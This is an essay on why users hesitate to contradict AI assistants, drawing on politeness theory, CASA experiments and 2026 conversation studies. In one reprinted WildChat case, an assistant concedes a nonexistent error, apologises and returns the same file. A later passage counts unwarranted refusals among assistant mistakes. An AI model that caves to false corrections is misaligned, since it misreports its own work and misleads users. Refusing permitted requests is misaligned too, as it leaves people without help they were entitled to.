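# Making It Socially Easy for Users to Contradict an AI Assistant

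## What makes contradicting someone socially costly?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They make mistakes, and the user is often the last person who can catch a mistake before it does harm. For example, a user might copy a wrong figure into an invoice or essay that nobody else checks. A user contradicts the assistant, or objects, by telling it that something it said or did is wrong, whether or not the user is right. When the user is right, the contradiction is a correction.

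People often leave corrections unspoken. Telling a colleague that a sum is wrong can embarrass both the colleague and the person who speaks up, who is especially likely to be embarrassed if the sum was right. The social cost of contradicting someone is the embarrassment, awkwardness and disapproval a person expects from doing it, excluding the effort and time it takes. Researchers disagree about whether users bear any social cost when they contradict a machine. The theory of why this cost arises between people is about seventy years old and much better developed, and it begins with the notion of face.

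### Face

In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), the sociologist Erving Goffman observes that a person who meets others always takes a "line", a pattern of words and acts that expresses a view of the situation and of the people in it. Face is the positive social value that the person claims through that line. A doctor on a ward round claims to be competent and in charge, and the claim holds as long as the others present go along with it. Face therefore depends partly on other people, and Goffman describes it as "only on loan" from society.

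People are reluctant to contradict each other because members of a group expect one another to show self-respect and to spare the feelings of those present. People who meet both expectations mostly let each other's lines stand, so their agreement is a "working" one, in which they pay lip service to judgments they do not share. Goffman lists discretion among the ordinary ways of protecting someone else's face. It includes leaving unsaid any fact that would contradict what the other person has claimed. Street salesmen exploit this consideration by taking a line that will be discredited unless the customer buys, and some customers buy to spare the salesman a scene.

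In Goffman's view, two people can disagree openly and keep face if each shows respect for the other. When something happens that nobody can overlook, he describes the usual repair as four moves: someone challenges the offender, the offender offers an apology or an excuse, the offended party accepts it, and the offender shows gratitude. If the offender refuses to give way, the challenger must escalate, leave in a huff, or stay and be seen to have bluffed. Goffman had breaches of conduct in mind more than errors of fact, but a person who says "that's wrong" and hears "no, it isn't" is in much the same position as the challenger.

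Goffman supports the account with anecdotes, etiquette and other people's fieldwork, but does not measure anything. The essay also does not settle why people protect each other's face. They may do it out of affection, because they believe the other person has a right to it, because they fear hostility, or because they want to keep looking considerate. Researchers who observe only the polite behaviour cannot tell which motive produced it.

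### How people word an objection

In *Universals in language usage* (1978), the linguistic anthropologists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson used the concept of face to explain why speakers of unrelated languages phrase delicate remarks in strikingly similar ways. They studied Tamil in south India, the Mayan language Tzeltal in Mexico, and English in Britain and the United States. They divided face into positive face, the want to have others approve of what one wants and is, and negative face, the want to act without interference.

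A face-threatening act is any utterance that puts the speaker's or hearer's positive or negative face at risk. eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a teaching page from the University of Southampton, lists Brown and Levinson's examples: contradictions, disagreements and criticisms threaten the hearer's positive face, while orders, requests, reminders and advice threaten the hearer's negative face. A correction often threatens both, since it tells people that they erred and asks them to do something about it. Apologies threaten the positive face of the person apologizing, which matters to an objector who turns out to be mistaken.

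The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) draws the speaker's next choices as a tree. The speaker first decides whether to perform the act at all. A speaker who goes ahead can do so off record, with a hint vague enough to deny, or on record, with a clear intention. On record, the speaker can be bald or can add "redress", wording that restores some of the face the act takes away. Redress can attend to positive face, through friendliness and common ground, or to negative face, through apology and deference. The five resulting strategies, from bluntest to most cautious, are bald, positive politeness, negative politeness, hinting and silence.

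Which one a speaker picks depends, according to Brown and Levinson, on how heavy the threat is:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act. D is the social distance between speaker and hearer. P is the hearer's power over the speaker, so it adds weight when a clerk corrects a manager but hardly any in the reverse case. R is how serious an imposition the speakers' culture considers this kind of act to be. The speaker judges D, P and R, and a higher W should lead the speaker to choose a more cautious option from the list.

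Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 0.5 mg of a drug and writes 5 mg on the chart. A nurse notices.

| Strategy | To a senior doctor | To a trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | "This dose is wrong. It should be 0.5." | "That's wrong. It's 0.5." |
| Positive politeness | "You're always careful with this drug, so I knew you'd want to see this: it's down as 5, and we give 0.5." | "We've all lost a decimal point. Let's fix this one: 0.5, not 5." |
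| Negative politeness | "I'm so sorry to interrupt. Could I possibly ask you to look at this dose again? I was expecting 0.5." | "Could you check this before I give it? I think it should be 0.5." |
| Hinting | "That's more than I usually see on this ward." | "Five milligrams?" |
| Silence | The nurse says nothing to the doctor and rings the pharmacist. | The nurse says nothing to the trainee and asks another doctor to rewrite the entry. |

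Some invented numbers, on a scale of 1 to 5, show how the formula works. The nurse barely knows the senior doctor (D = 4), who can make life on the ward unpleasant (P = 5), and pointing out a tenfold error is fairly serious (R = 3), so the total is 12. For a trainee on the same shift, D might be 2 and P might be 1, which with the same R gives 6, so the nurse would be expected to be blunter with the trainee. But Goffman remarks that the more face people have, the more events can clash with it, so R could be higher for the senior doctor even when the error is the same.

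The sum leaves out the danger to the patient. A hint such as "more than I usually see" spares the doctor embarrassment, but the doctor may mistake it for small talk and ignore it. Brown and Levinson do allow for urgency. Speakers drop the softening when there is no time for it, or when the warning is plainly in the hearer's interest, and a nurse already holding the syringe would presumably just say "stop". The worrying case is the ordinary one, where the danger is real but doesn't seem urgent, and the wording most likely to be understood is also the most socially risky for the speaker.

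Because W is a sum, a hearer cannot tell from cautious wording which of the three terms prompted it. *Derivative hypotheses*, a chapter in the 1987 edition of Brown and Levinson's work, points out that speakers can exploit this ambiguity to try to "re-rank" the terms. A nurse who corrects the senior doctor in the casual tone of the trainee column is asking, in a small way, to be treated as an equal, which the doctor may or may not accept.

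It is less clear how these terms apply to an AI assistant. Distance might shrink over months of daily use, or it might have no sensible value where there is no relationship. Power in the usual sense should be close to zero, since an assistant does not dismiss, grade or promote its users. A user may still depend on it to finish a half-done job. A user may also defer to what it seems to know, but this fits the theory poorly, because people who defer to knowledge may simply believe the answer and so have no objection to soften. R carries over most easily, since pointing out a wrong comma is a smaller matter than rejecting the premise of an hour's work.

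All three terms apply only if the hearer has face to lose. If users think the assistant has none, W no longer applies, and the model predicts that they will object baldly, however distant or impressive the assistant seems. Experiments can test whether people do apply social rules to machines, as the research programme called computers as social actors holds.

### Agreement is the easy reply

Brown and Levinson reason from what speakers want, but conversation analysts found a compatible pattern without starting from face. They study recordings of everyday talk, transcribed down to pauses of a tenth of a second. Anita Pomerantz (1984) examined how people respond to an assessment, such as a remark that the weather is lovely. Agreement tends to come at once and in plain words, while disagreement tends to come after a pause or a "well", and often behind a token agreement. The pattern reverses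 after self-criticism, when listeners disagree promptly and hesitate before agreeing.

In conversation, people usually let speakers correct their own mistakes. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks described this pattern in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), which studied problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. Speakers mostly fix their own problems within the same turn. Listeners who notice a problem wait until the turn is over, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. Even then, they usually point out the problem and let the speaker correct it. In one transcript, Ken says that somebody "likes that waider over there". Al, who clearly knows the right word, says only "Wait-er?", and Ken replies "Waitress, sorry."

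Listeners rarely correct a speaker in these recordings, and when they do, they tend to phrase the correction as a guess ("Quail, I think"), a question ("Y'mean narrow?") or a joke. Schegloff and colleagues suggest that this has more to do with how conversation proceeds than with feelings. A listener who understood a remark well enough to correct it also understood it well enough to reply, and a reply is what would normally come next. Someone who stops to correct has therefore chosen to take an extra step, and the other person tends to hear it as disagreement.

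Schegloff and colleagues state that "preference" is a technical term for how talk is organised and does not refer to anyone's motives, so the pattern is consistent with a fear of embarrassment but does not prove it. They describe the imbalance with phrases such as "vastly more common" and give no counts. Much of their material also concerns slips of the tongue and misheard names, and correcting these is quite different from telling people that they have their facts wrong.

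People don't always soften corrections. The same researchers noticed, from limited material, that parents correct children fairly freely, and thought this might extend to anyone still learning a skill. Children may not soften much among themselves either. Goodwin (1983), in *Aggravated Correction and Disagreement in Children's Conversations*, used more than 175 sequences of correction and disagreement among urban Black children to study the "aggravated" kind, which speakers deliver without softening. Softening depends on the setting, and people who know how to do it may see no need to.

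When people talk, a short silence after a mistake prompts the speaker to reconsider what they said. In a typed exchange, an ordinary chat assistant produces its whole answer and then does nothing until the next message arrives, so a user's doubtful pause has no effect. If the assistant has not caught the mistake while writing the answer, the user has to point it out in words.

### Does the theory hold everywhere?

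The most criticized part of Brown and Levinson's work is their claim to have found "general pan-human principles" beneath the variety of polite behaviour. They relied mainly on three languages, with examples from others, which is a narrow base for a claim about everyone. Some critics also see negative face as a Western concern with personal autonomy. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Japanese speakers attend more to their place in a group than to a private territory, and that they must mark the relationship even in a sentence like "today is Saturday". That sentence contains no threat to soften, but the speaker still has to choose a level of politeness. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, discusses how politeness as a strategic device relates to politeness as "social indexing", a display of each person's social position. She attributes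 the lack of an agreed definition to a constant tension between what is universal in politeness and what is specific to a language.

Other critics object to the theory's psychology. Brown and Levinson assume a speaker who reasons from goals to the best means of reaching them, but Richard Watts, in *Politeness* (2003), doubts that politeness reduces to this kind of rational calculation. Watts also treats their notion of face as a redefinition of Goffman's. This view has some merit, because Goffman's face exists in the interaction between people, while Brown and Levinson's is a pair of wants that each individual brings to it.

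The usual reply to the objection about universality is that only the framework is meant to be universal. What counts as a loss of face varies between cultures, and R is in the formula partly to account for this. This reply protects the theory but makes it harder to refute. In *Brown and Levinson's face*, O'Driscoll (2007) makes a more modest defence. It sets aside whether the whole model is true and argues that positive and negative face are useful for understanding talk across cultures, over a wider range of moves than Brown and Levinson allowed. Dimitrova-Galaczi thinks part of the dispute would disappear if scholars separated the everyday word "politeness" from the theoretical term. Brown's survey, *Politeness and impoliteness* (2017), records a shift towards studying politeness as something people negotiate during an interaction, which is closer to Goffman's original approach.

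The findings on correction have held up better across languages, so far as anyone has checked. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, studied conversations in three dialects of Tai, including Siamese, and found that repair was organised identically to repair in English. This is a single comparison, and it concerns repair, not politeness in general.

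For a question about AI assistants, it seems safest to use the vocabulary without relying on the formula. Contradicting someone probably carries some risk to face in most societies. The degree of risk, the people with whom it arises, and the wording that makes it bearable will vary, so a result from American students may not hold for office workers in Osaka.

### Four costs

The term "social cost" still covers several things that an assistant's designer would want to distinguish. The nurse at the chart has four reasons not to contradict someone, and only three of them are social.

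A nurse who contradicts a doctor may embarrass the doctor and feel bad on the doctor's behalf. Goffman describes people as involved in the face of others as immediately as in their own. Of the social deterrents to contradicting someone, this discomfort depends most directly on who or what is being contradicted. A user who thinks of an assistant as a tool has no reason to feel it.

The nurse may also be wrong. If this patient is on an unusual regime and 5 mg is correct, the nurse has challenged a colleague for nothing and must apologise. This possibility threatens the nurse's own face, and the threat grows with the nurse's doubt. Writing about work teams in 1999, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson drew on Goffman's *On Face-Work* (1955), reprinted in *Interaction Ritual*, for the point that speaking up puts a person's image at risk. With an assistant, this threat could outlast the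 threat to the other party's face. People can feel foolish after a confident mistake even when nobody with feelings has witnessed it, though they probably feel it less.

The nurse may also find it harder to contradict the doctor when other people are listening, such as the patient, students, or another nurse. Onlookers can think badly of the nurse for being wrong, or for being rude even when right, and their presence makes the doctor's embarrassment worse. Most conversations with assistants have no audience, but some do, as when a team shares a chat or an employer keeps the logs. In those cases, the user's caution may have nothing to do with the assistant's supposed feelings.

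Finally, contradicting someone takes effort. The nurse has to find the doctor, interrupt and explain. Schegloff and colleagues observe that when a listener raises a problem and leaves the speaker to fix it, the repair takes at least two further turns, whereas speakers who catch their own slip usually fix it in the same turn. A user who objects to an assistant has to work out what is wrong, type it, read a new answer and check that too. Many will find it quicker to correct the error themselves and close the window, as they would with a pocket calculator.

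## Are people polite to computers and chatbots?

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and several colleagues developed the idea that people apply social rules to machines. They argued, in a research programme called computers as social actors (CASA), that people do this automatically, even though they know a computer is not a person. CASA still has a following, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks for users, uses it as the theoretical basis for its discussion of politeness. However, CASA's best-known experiment has fared badly since the 1990s.

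### Rating a computer to its face

Customers usually say nicer things about a haircut to the hairdresser who asks than to a friend who asks an hour later. Their answers to the hairdresser also vary less, since most customers settle on the same few compliments. Nass and his colleagues wanted to know whether people would respond the same way to a computer that asked about its own work.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. The computer first tutors the participant by displaying 20 facts about American culture, such as "Forty-three percent of American teenagers kiss on the first date". The participant marks how much they already knew about each. The experimenter says that the computer picks the facts from a pool of a thousand to suit the participant's knowledge. Everyone actually sees the same 20 facts in the same order,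 and the experimenter tells them otherwise to make the session feel like an interaction.

Participants then take a test of twelve multiple-choice questions, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. They wrongly believe that every question has a correct answer. The computer goes through the test question by question and marks the same eight answers right for everyone. Along the way it praises its own tutoring, to make it obvious what a polite person would say next. A typical message ends, "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well."

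Finally, the participant rates the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly", "accurate" and "fair". Some participants do this on the computer they have just used, and others on an identical computer in the next room. Both groups answer the same questions, so higher ratings from the group that stays at the same computer suggest that people are being polite to it. The researchers will read the answers in either case, so politeness towards them should affect both groups equally. The designers also kept human touches to a minimum. The text version had no pictures or voice, and the messages on screen used "this computer" where a person would say "I".

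Nass and his colleagues reported the result in 1994, with ten people in each condition. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) describes two studies of 30 people each, both with a third group who answered on paper. In the first study, the computers communicated by text, and people rated the computer more highly and more uniformly when they answered on it than when they answered on another machine or on paper. The second study found the same with computers that spoke. The participants used computers every day and many wrote their own programs, so they were unlikely to think that the machine had feelings. They denied having been polite to it.

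The weakness of these studies is their small size. With ten people in a group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations (written as *d*) to be statistically significant. Researchers running an experiment this small can therefore find only a very large effect or none, and chance differences between the groups can look like a very large effect. The effects in the Nass studies ranged from 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations, while social psychologists more typically find effects of about 0.4.

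### Attempts to repeat it

Heyselaar repeated the text version in 2022, using the original scripts, with 132 people recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one (*d* = −0.03). The ratings also varied by about the same amount in both conditions, so the supposed sign of white lies did not reappear either. With groups of 74 and 58, a true difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely, which rules out an effect close to the original in size but not a small one.

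Heyselaar suggests that participants may have been polite to both computers because people now tend to assume that computers are connected, and so may have felt that the first would receive what they typed into the second. The averages fit this explanation: both match the 5.6 that Nass's participants gave on the computer they were rating, and neither is near the franker 4.5 they gave elsewhere. But comparing Dutch volunteers in 2022 with Stanford undergraduates three decades earlier is a weak basis for any conclusion, and the Dutch group may simply have liked the tutor more. A paper questionnaire would have helped to test the explanation, but Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. The replication also used a modern desktop computer because the original model was unobtainable.

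Other researchers had already tried the same comparison on different devices. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 1999 paper, a robot experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and records it as failed. In that experiment, 107 students at a German military university chatted for a minute and a half with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and said it wanted to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. The students then rated Pepper and the conversation by answering questions from Pepper itself, a different robot, or a tablet.

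| Who ran it | What people rated | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues, 1994 | Desktop tutor | 20 in the two computer conditions | 5.6 to its face, 4.5 on another computer |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Life-sized character on a screen | 63 | Higher for competence when the character asked (*d* = 0.66); no significant difference on three other scales |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | Computers and websites | 72 | No significant difference between computers; a moderate one between websites (*d* = 0.49) |
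| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | 108 | No difference between the same phone and another one; lower ratings when people answered on their own phone |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Humanoid robot | 107 | No significant difference in liking or in the quality of the conversation |
| Heyselaar | Desktop tutor | 132 | 5.7 in both conditions |

No later result in this table is nearly as large as the first, from 1994. The later findings could reflect a small effect that appears only in some settings, or no effect and some chance findings, since several of these experiments were small and tested more than one outcome. Leichtmann and Nitsch found somewhat higher liking when Pepper asked than when the other robot did (*d* = 0.41), but the range of plausible values ran from just below zero to 0.88, and Pepper scored no better in person than on the tablet. They calculate that detecting an effect of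 the size usual in social psychology would have required 222 people.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, count the screen character and smartphone studies as support for CASA. Each study found at least one significant difference, but neither found the across-the-board kindness that Nass had reported.

### When people think the machine is a person

Nass compared one computer with another, but other experiments compare a computer with the same computer presented as a person. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz asked 130 undergraduates to imagine that their plane had crashed in the desert and to rank twelve salvaged items, such as a torch and a mirror, by their value for survival. Each student then discussed the ranking by text with a partner. Half believed the partner was a computer program and half believed it was a student in the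 next room, but all received replies from the same script.

Students wrote longer messages to the "human" partner and spent more time on them. They also made about four times as many remarks that served the relationship rather than the task, averaging 11.9 with the "human" and 2.8 with the "computer". These included compliments, personal disclosures, advice and signs of giving way. Two coders who did not know the labels read the transcripts and could tell whether a student believed the partner was a human or a computer about 79% of the time.

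The count of 11.9 includes hostile remarks, and Shechtman and Horowitz list "You're wrong" among their examples of hostility. Students made somewhat more hostile remarks to the supposed human, although the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was clearest among assertive students with a bossy partner, who averaged nearly three hostile remarks when they thought the partner was a person, while most other groups averaged less than one. Assertive students did not react this way when they thought the same bossy sentences came from a computer. So a social relationship can make people more hostile as well as more tactful, and someone who feels no relationship with a machine may have one less reason to tell it off.

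Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, used the same trick with sound. Forty students sat a mock job interview in which a recorded voice, distorted so that it could pass for a human or a computer, asked ten questions. Students smiled more when they believed that the interviewer was human, and they filled silences after about 47% of the questions, compared with 28% for the "computer". The label made no clear difference to how competent or likeable they rated the interviewer. The study was too small to exclude such a difference, but it suggests that people can behave differently toward a computer without rating it differently. The researchers also tried to code signs of embarrassment, which would have been the most direct evidence of social discomfort, but the two coders agreed too little for the measure to be usable.

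A recent but very small experiment is consistent with this. In *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) watched 13 people assemble a shelf with either a robot arm or another person. Participants gave the robot more commands and softened their language more subtly with people.

None of this refutes the weaker form of CASA, since people can be less courteous to a machine than to a person and still show it some courtesy. The students who believed their partner was a computer made an average of 2.8 relationship remarks each. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that habit might explain these remarks, while a wish to build a relationship explains the much larger number that people make to each other. They also suggest that social remarks may be hard to filter out of ordinary language, whoever is listening,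 and that some participants may have been playing along.

### Four explanations

Nass and his collaborator Byron Reeves explained politeness to computers as mindless habit. On their account, human brains evolved when only living creatures, and mostly people, behaved socially. Anything that gives similar signals therefore triggers the same responses before a person has thought about it, and remembering that it is a machine takes effort. Reeves and Nass insisted that this holds for everyone, whatever their age or knowledge of technology. If they were right, the effect should have been as strong in 2022 as in 1994, because brains evolve too slowly to have changed in that time.

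That makes Heyselaar's result a problem for the strong form of the theory. According to Gambino and colleagues, CASA applies only to machines that give enough social cues and seem to be the source of what they communicate, unlike a telephone, which passes on somebody else's words. But nobody has specified how many cues are enough, so defenders of the theory could easily explain away a failed experiment by saying the machine gave too few. That explanation doesn't work here, because the desktop tutor of 2022 had the same sparse cues that were supposedly sufficient in 1994.

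A second explanation is that people consciously attribute human qualities to the machine. Nass rejected it because his participants denied doing so. People now admit to being polite more readily. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* reports that more than 55% of about a thousand people in the United States and Britain said they were consistently polite to AI. They don't necessarily believe an assistant can feel slighted. They may say "please" from habit, to set an example for a child, or half-jokingly as insurance against a robot uprising. If politeness is now partly deliberate, users can presumably also decide to drop it when it gets in the way.

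Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that the effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s few people had the internet at home, and a computer that praised anybody was a surprise. Heyselaar notes that studies tend to find CASA effects with technology that was new at the time of testing, and cites research in which enthusiasm for other machines wore off. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. People who chatted repeatedly with a "friend" chatbot over three weeks liked it less each time. These findings concern learning and liking, not politeness. The replication cannot show whether the effect has faded or was always smaller than the first small studies made it look. A proper test of novelty would compare newcomers with experienced users of the same machine.

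Gambino and colleagues propose that people have learned how to behave with machines. In psychology, a "script" is a remembered sequence of actions for a familiar situation, such as ordering a beer. CASA assumes that when a machine talks to people, they mindlessly follow a script they learned with other humans. By 2020 most people in rich countries had spent years using phone menus, voice assistants and customer-service bots, and Gambino and colleagues think they had formed separate scripts for these. If so, people could be blunt to a machine as mindlessly as Nass's participants were polite to one.

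This would account for much of the conflicting evidence, but almost any behaviour fits a script if researchers infer the script from the behaviour. To make the theory testable, they have to specify beforehand what the machine script contains. The obvious candidate for an AI assistant comes from search engines, where a person who gets a bad result changes the query or gives up, and never thinks to tell the search engine it was wrong. A user who follows that routine will leave many errors unchallenged without feeling any embarrassment.

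### Language-model chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT gives far more social signals than the desktop tutor did. It says "I", responds to what the user has just written and apologises for mistakes. A null result with a desktop computer therefore does not settle how people treat chatbots. Heyselaar predicts that chatbots will produce the same null result once they are no longer novel.

*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how users address a chatbot. It had 1,684 people do a series of text-based tasks with an AI system and counted linguistic markers of politeness in their messages. Politeness declined during the session, rose briefly when a second task began, and then declined again. It also faded faster than in an existing set of conversations between people. This comparison is weaker evidence than the decline within sessions, because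 the experiment did not randomly assign anyone to a human partner, and the people in the older conversations may have differed in other ways. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the experiment took place between May and July 2024 and used a single unnamed model.

The brief recovery at the start of the second task suggests that some of this politeness is part of how people open a conversation. They begin a new piece of business with a greeting or a "could you", and drop such phrases once they are under way. If so, little of this politeness will remain when an error appears mid-task. Novelty alone does not explain the pattern well. After adjustment for other differences, daily AI use was associated with slightly more politeness, although frequent users appeared less polite before adjustment. Showing a human face beside the chatbot's messages slowed the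 decline, as expected under both the habit and the conscious explanations.

People may also be more polite to chatbots when they speak than when they type. Hu and colleagues had 25 university students interact with ChatGPT by voice and by text. According to Mehta and colleagues, the students used more politeness markers when speaking and also rated ChatGPT as more conscious. They may have been more polite because ChatGPT seemed more conscious, or because people speak more politely than they type to anyone. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group who spoke and typed to a human, which the study lacked.

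How polite people say they are is a poor guide to what they type. Although 55% describe themselves as consistently polite, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classed users as polite or deferential in only 6% of the conversations with AI that it examined.

The most useful evidence would be a version of Nass's experiment with a current chatbot, but a non-exhaustive search found none. The experimenter would first have to decide what "the same computer" means. A desktop tutor is a single machine, but for a chatbot it could mean the conversation in which the user did the work, a new conversation with the same model, or anything with the same brand. Users may see this differently from engineers. In one of Nass's later studies, Japanese participants returned a favour to a second computer only if it was the same brand as the one that had helped them. The loophole in Heyselaar's replication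 would also be a bigger problem, because users have good reason to think that the company stores whatever they type. An experimenter could reduce this problem by collecting some of the ratings on paper, as Nass did in 1999.

### What a kind rating leaves out

Even if the 1994 result were entirely sound, it would show only that people add about a point to their ratings when a computer asks about itself. It would tell us much less about whether a user will tell an assistant that it put the wrong date on a contract.

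Nass's participants were giving opinions. Nobody could show that the tutor deserved a 6 for friendliness rather than a 7, and a generous rating did them no harm. But a user who keeps quiet about the date is left with a faulty contract. Users therefore have a selfish reason to speak up that Nass's participants lacked, and people who flatter a computer in a questionnaire might still correct it without hesitation.

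Other differences work in the opposite direction. The questionnaire requires an answer, but users usually have to decide for themselves to correct an assistant, and doing so interrupts their work. They could also fix the date by hand and say nothing, which the questionnaire doesn't allow. So neither the inflated ratings in 1994 nor their absence in Heyselaar's replication shows how freely people correct machines. Someone might bluntly correct an assistant several times and still give it five stars because the contract got done, while a colleague might give it one star without ever mentioning what was wrong.

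The original procedure gave participants a reason to contradict the computer. It marked four of each participant's twelve answers wrong, on questions that had no right answer, and some people must have doubted the marking. They could express this on the questionnaire only indirectly, by giving a low score for "accurate" or "fair", which the researchers then combined with the scores for "fun" and "warm". The robot experiment gave participants even less to object to, since Pepper asked harmless questions and made no deliberate mistakes. Leichtmann and Nitsch themselves suggest that small errors or a more controversial conversation might have given the students a reason to be polite.

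Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots*, studied something closer to contradiction. They had 40 people answer questions from a robot or a human that were awkward to answer and designed to draw a "no". People used more indirect politeness when saying "no" to the human than to the robot. This is direct evidence that people word disagreement less carefully with a machine, at least with a robot in a laboratory. But the robot had asked for an answer, so the participants did not have to decide whether to speak up.

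## How often do users contradict AI assistants, and in what words?

The participants in these experiments spoke because a researcher or a robot had asked them something. People using an assistant at work or at home have to object unprompted, and records of their conversations give some idea of how often they do.

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations from people who used OpenAI's models for free on a website in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote and the replies. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* covers 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's assistant. The Stanford researchers who ran that study never saw the conversations. They wrote questions for an Anthropic tool, which used a language model to label each conversation and gave them totals for groups of similar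 conversations. The percentages are approximate because the researchers tuned each question on only ten WildChat conversations.

### Counting objections

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 user replies to claims or recommendations that could be checked. The replies came from WildChat and a second collection of conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. In 28.7% of the replies, the user checked the answer or challenged it. Checking includes asking for a source or typing "Are you sure?", while challenging means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing a different one, so outright contradictions made up only part of the 28.7%. Some conversations contained many contradictions and others none.

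It is hard to say whether 28.7% is a lot, because the replies followed both right and wrong answers. To account for this, Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, selected WildChat conversations in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with it. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant disagreed and 8.2% after it agreed. Users pushed back against 19.3% of the disagreements that a language model judged correct and 23.8% of those it judged mistaken.

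Users' objections depended much less on whether the assistant was wrong than on whether it had contradicted them. Many objections in these records are probably wrong, made by people defending an opinion. The 23.8% is also low, given that these users had already taken a position and were apparently right. Some may have been persuaded, and others may not have cared enough to argue. Part of the gap is probably measurement error, because the model used to detect pushback found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate test set. "Mistaken" covered unwarranted refusals as well as factual errors.

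### When a conversation runs into trouble

The Stanford researchers found "friction", meaning anything that slowed a user's progress and not just assistant errors, in 49.7% of conversations. The most common cause, in 42% of these cases, was a vague request that the assistant misread. Hallucination, where the assistant makes something up, was the main source of friction in 8.3% of these cases, or about 4% of all conversations.

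Users mostly tried to fix the problem. They attempted a repair in 49.7% of friction conversations and reworded or repeated the request in another 22.3%. Repairs include correcting the assistant, but also actions that don't contradict it, such as pasting in a document it could not open. In about 21% of friction conversations, the user was passive. Some of these users dropped the topic, and others complained without saying exactly what was wrong.

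Direct objections tended to go well. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* reports a productive outcome in 81.5% of conversations in which the user challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of those in which the user corrected a factual error, compared with 61.8% for repairs of all kinds. This doesn't prove that hesitant users would do as well by speaking up. Users who can say exactly what is wrong have probably understood the problem already, and the ones who reword their request instead may be those who can't.

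"Productive" is also a language model's judgement of the conversation, and a conversation can look productive when the assistant gives in to a mistaken objection. In a WildChat conversation that the study reprints, the assistant supplied a settings file for a browser extension and the user asked, "doesn't it need a name field", although the file already had one. The assistant agreed, apologised and supplied the same file again. A reader who didn't check the code would think the user had corrected a real error.

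### Less criticism at the highest stakes

The same study sorted conversations by what users mainly did with the assistant's output: use it as it was, ask for explanations, adapt it, criticise it and request specific changes, or reject it. It then compared four levels of stakes. "Ephemeral" tasks, such as personal notes, affect only the user. "Operational" tasks matter within a team, "consequential" ones affect outsiders or are hard to undo, and "high-stakes" ones, such as regulatory filings, could do severe damage.

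Criticism peaked at 18% on operational tasks, while rejection stayed at 1–2% throughout. On high-stakes tasks, 52% of conversations were mainly about adapting the output, 21% about understanding it and 13% about using it directly. If the five categories cover every conversation, criticism accounted for about 12 or 13% of those on high-stakes tasks.

People criticise less when an error would be more serious, and the researchers warn that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. They also suggest, more reassuringly, that users may examine high-stakes output most closely before relying on it. In support of this, the share of conversations devoted mainly to understanding rose from 11% on consequential tasks to 21% on high-stakes ones. Each conversation received only one label, so an increase in one category's share had to reduce the combined share of the others. A user who asked six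 questions about a contract and then found a mistake in it might well count under "understand".

The kind of work changes too. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24%. Someone who needs help with a contract often can't tell whether a clause is wrong, so asking what it means is a sensible first step. Such users may also worry about looking foolish, but not knowing the field could explain the figures by itself. A greater concern is that they may ask for an explanation, receive a plausible one and stop there.

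### Long conversations and finished products

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for eleven habits of skilled use in 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, the user "iterated", building on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. Users were 5.6 times more likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they iterated than in the rest.

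The ratio probably overstates the effect of iteration. Someone who questions an answer has usually declined to accept it and move on, so the two behaviors overlap partly by definition. Longer conversations also give users more chances to question something. Questioning here means asking the assistant to explain its rationale, which a curious user may do without thinking anything is wrong.

When Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an app, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, although they gave more detailed instructions about what they wanted. Anthropic suggests that a polished product may look finished and so discourage questions. But people can also test a program by running it or show a draft to a colleague, and neither appears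 in the conversation. Accuracy may also matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout.

Only 30% of conversations included instructions about how Claude should behave, such as "Push back if my assumptions are wrong" or a request to say what it was unsure about. In the other 70%, users had not set any expectation that they or Claude might disagree.

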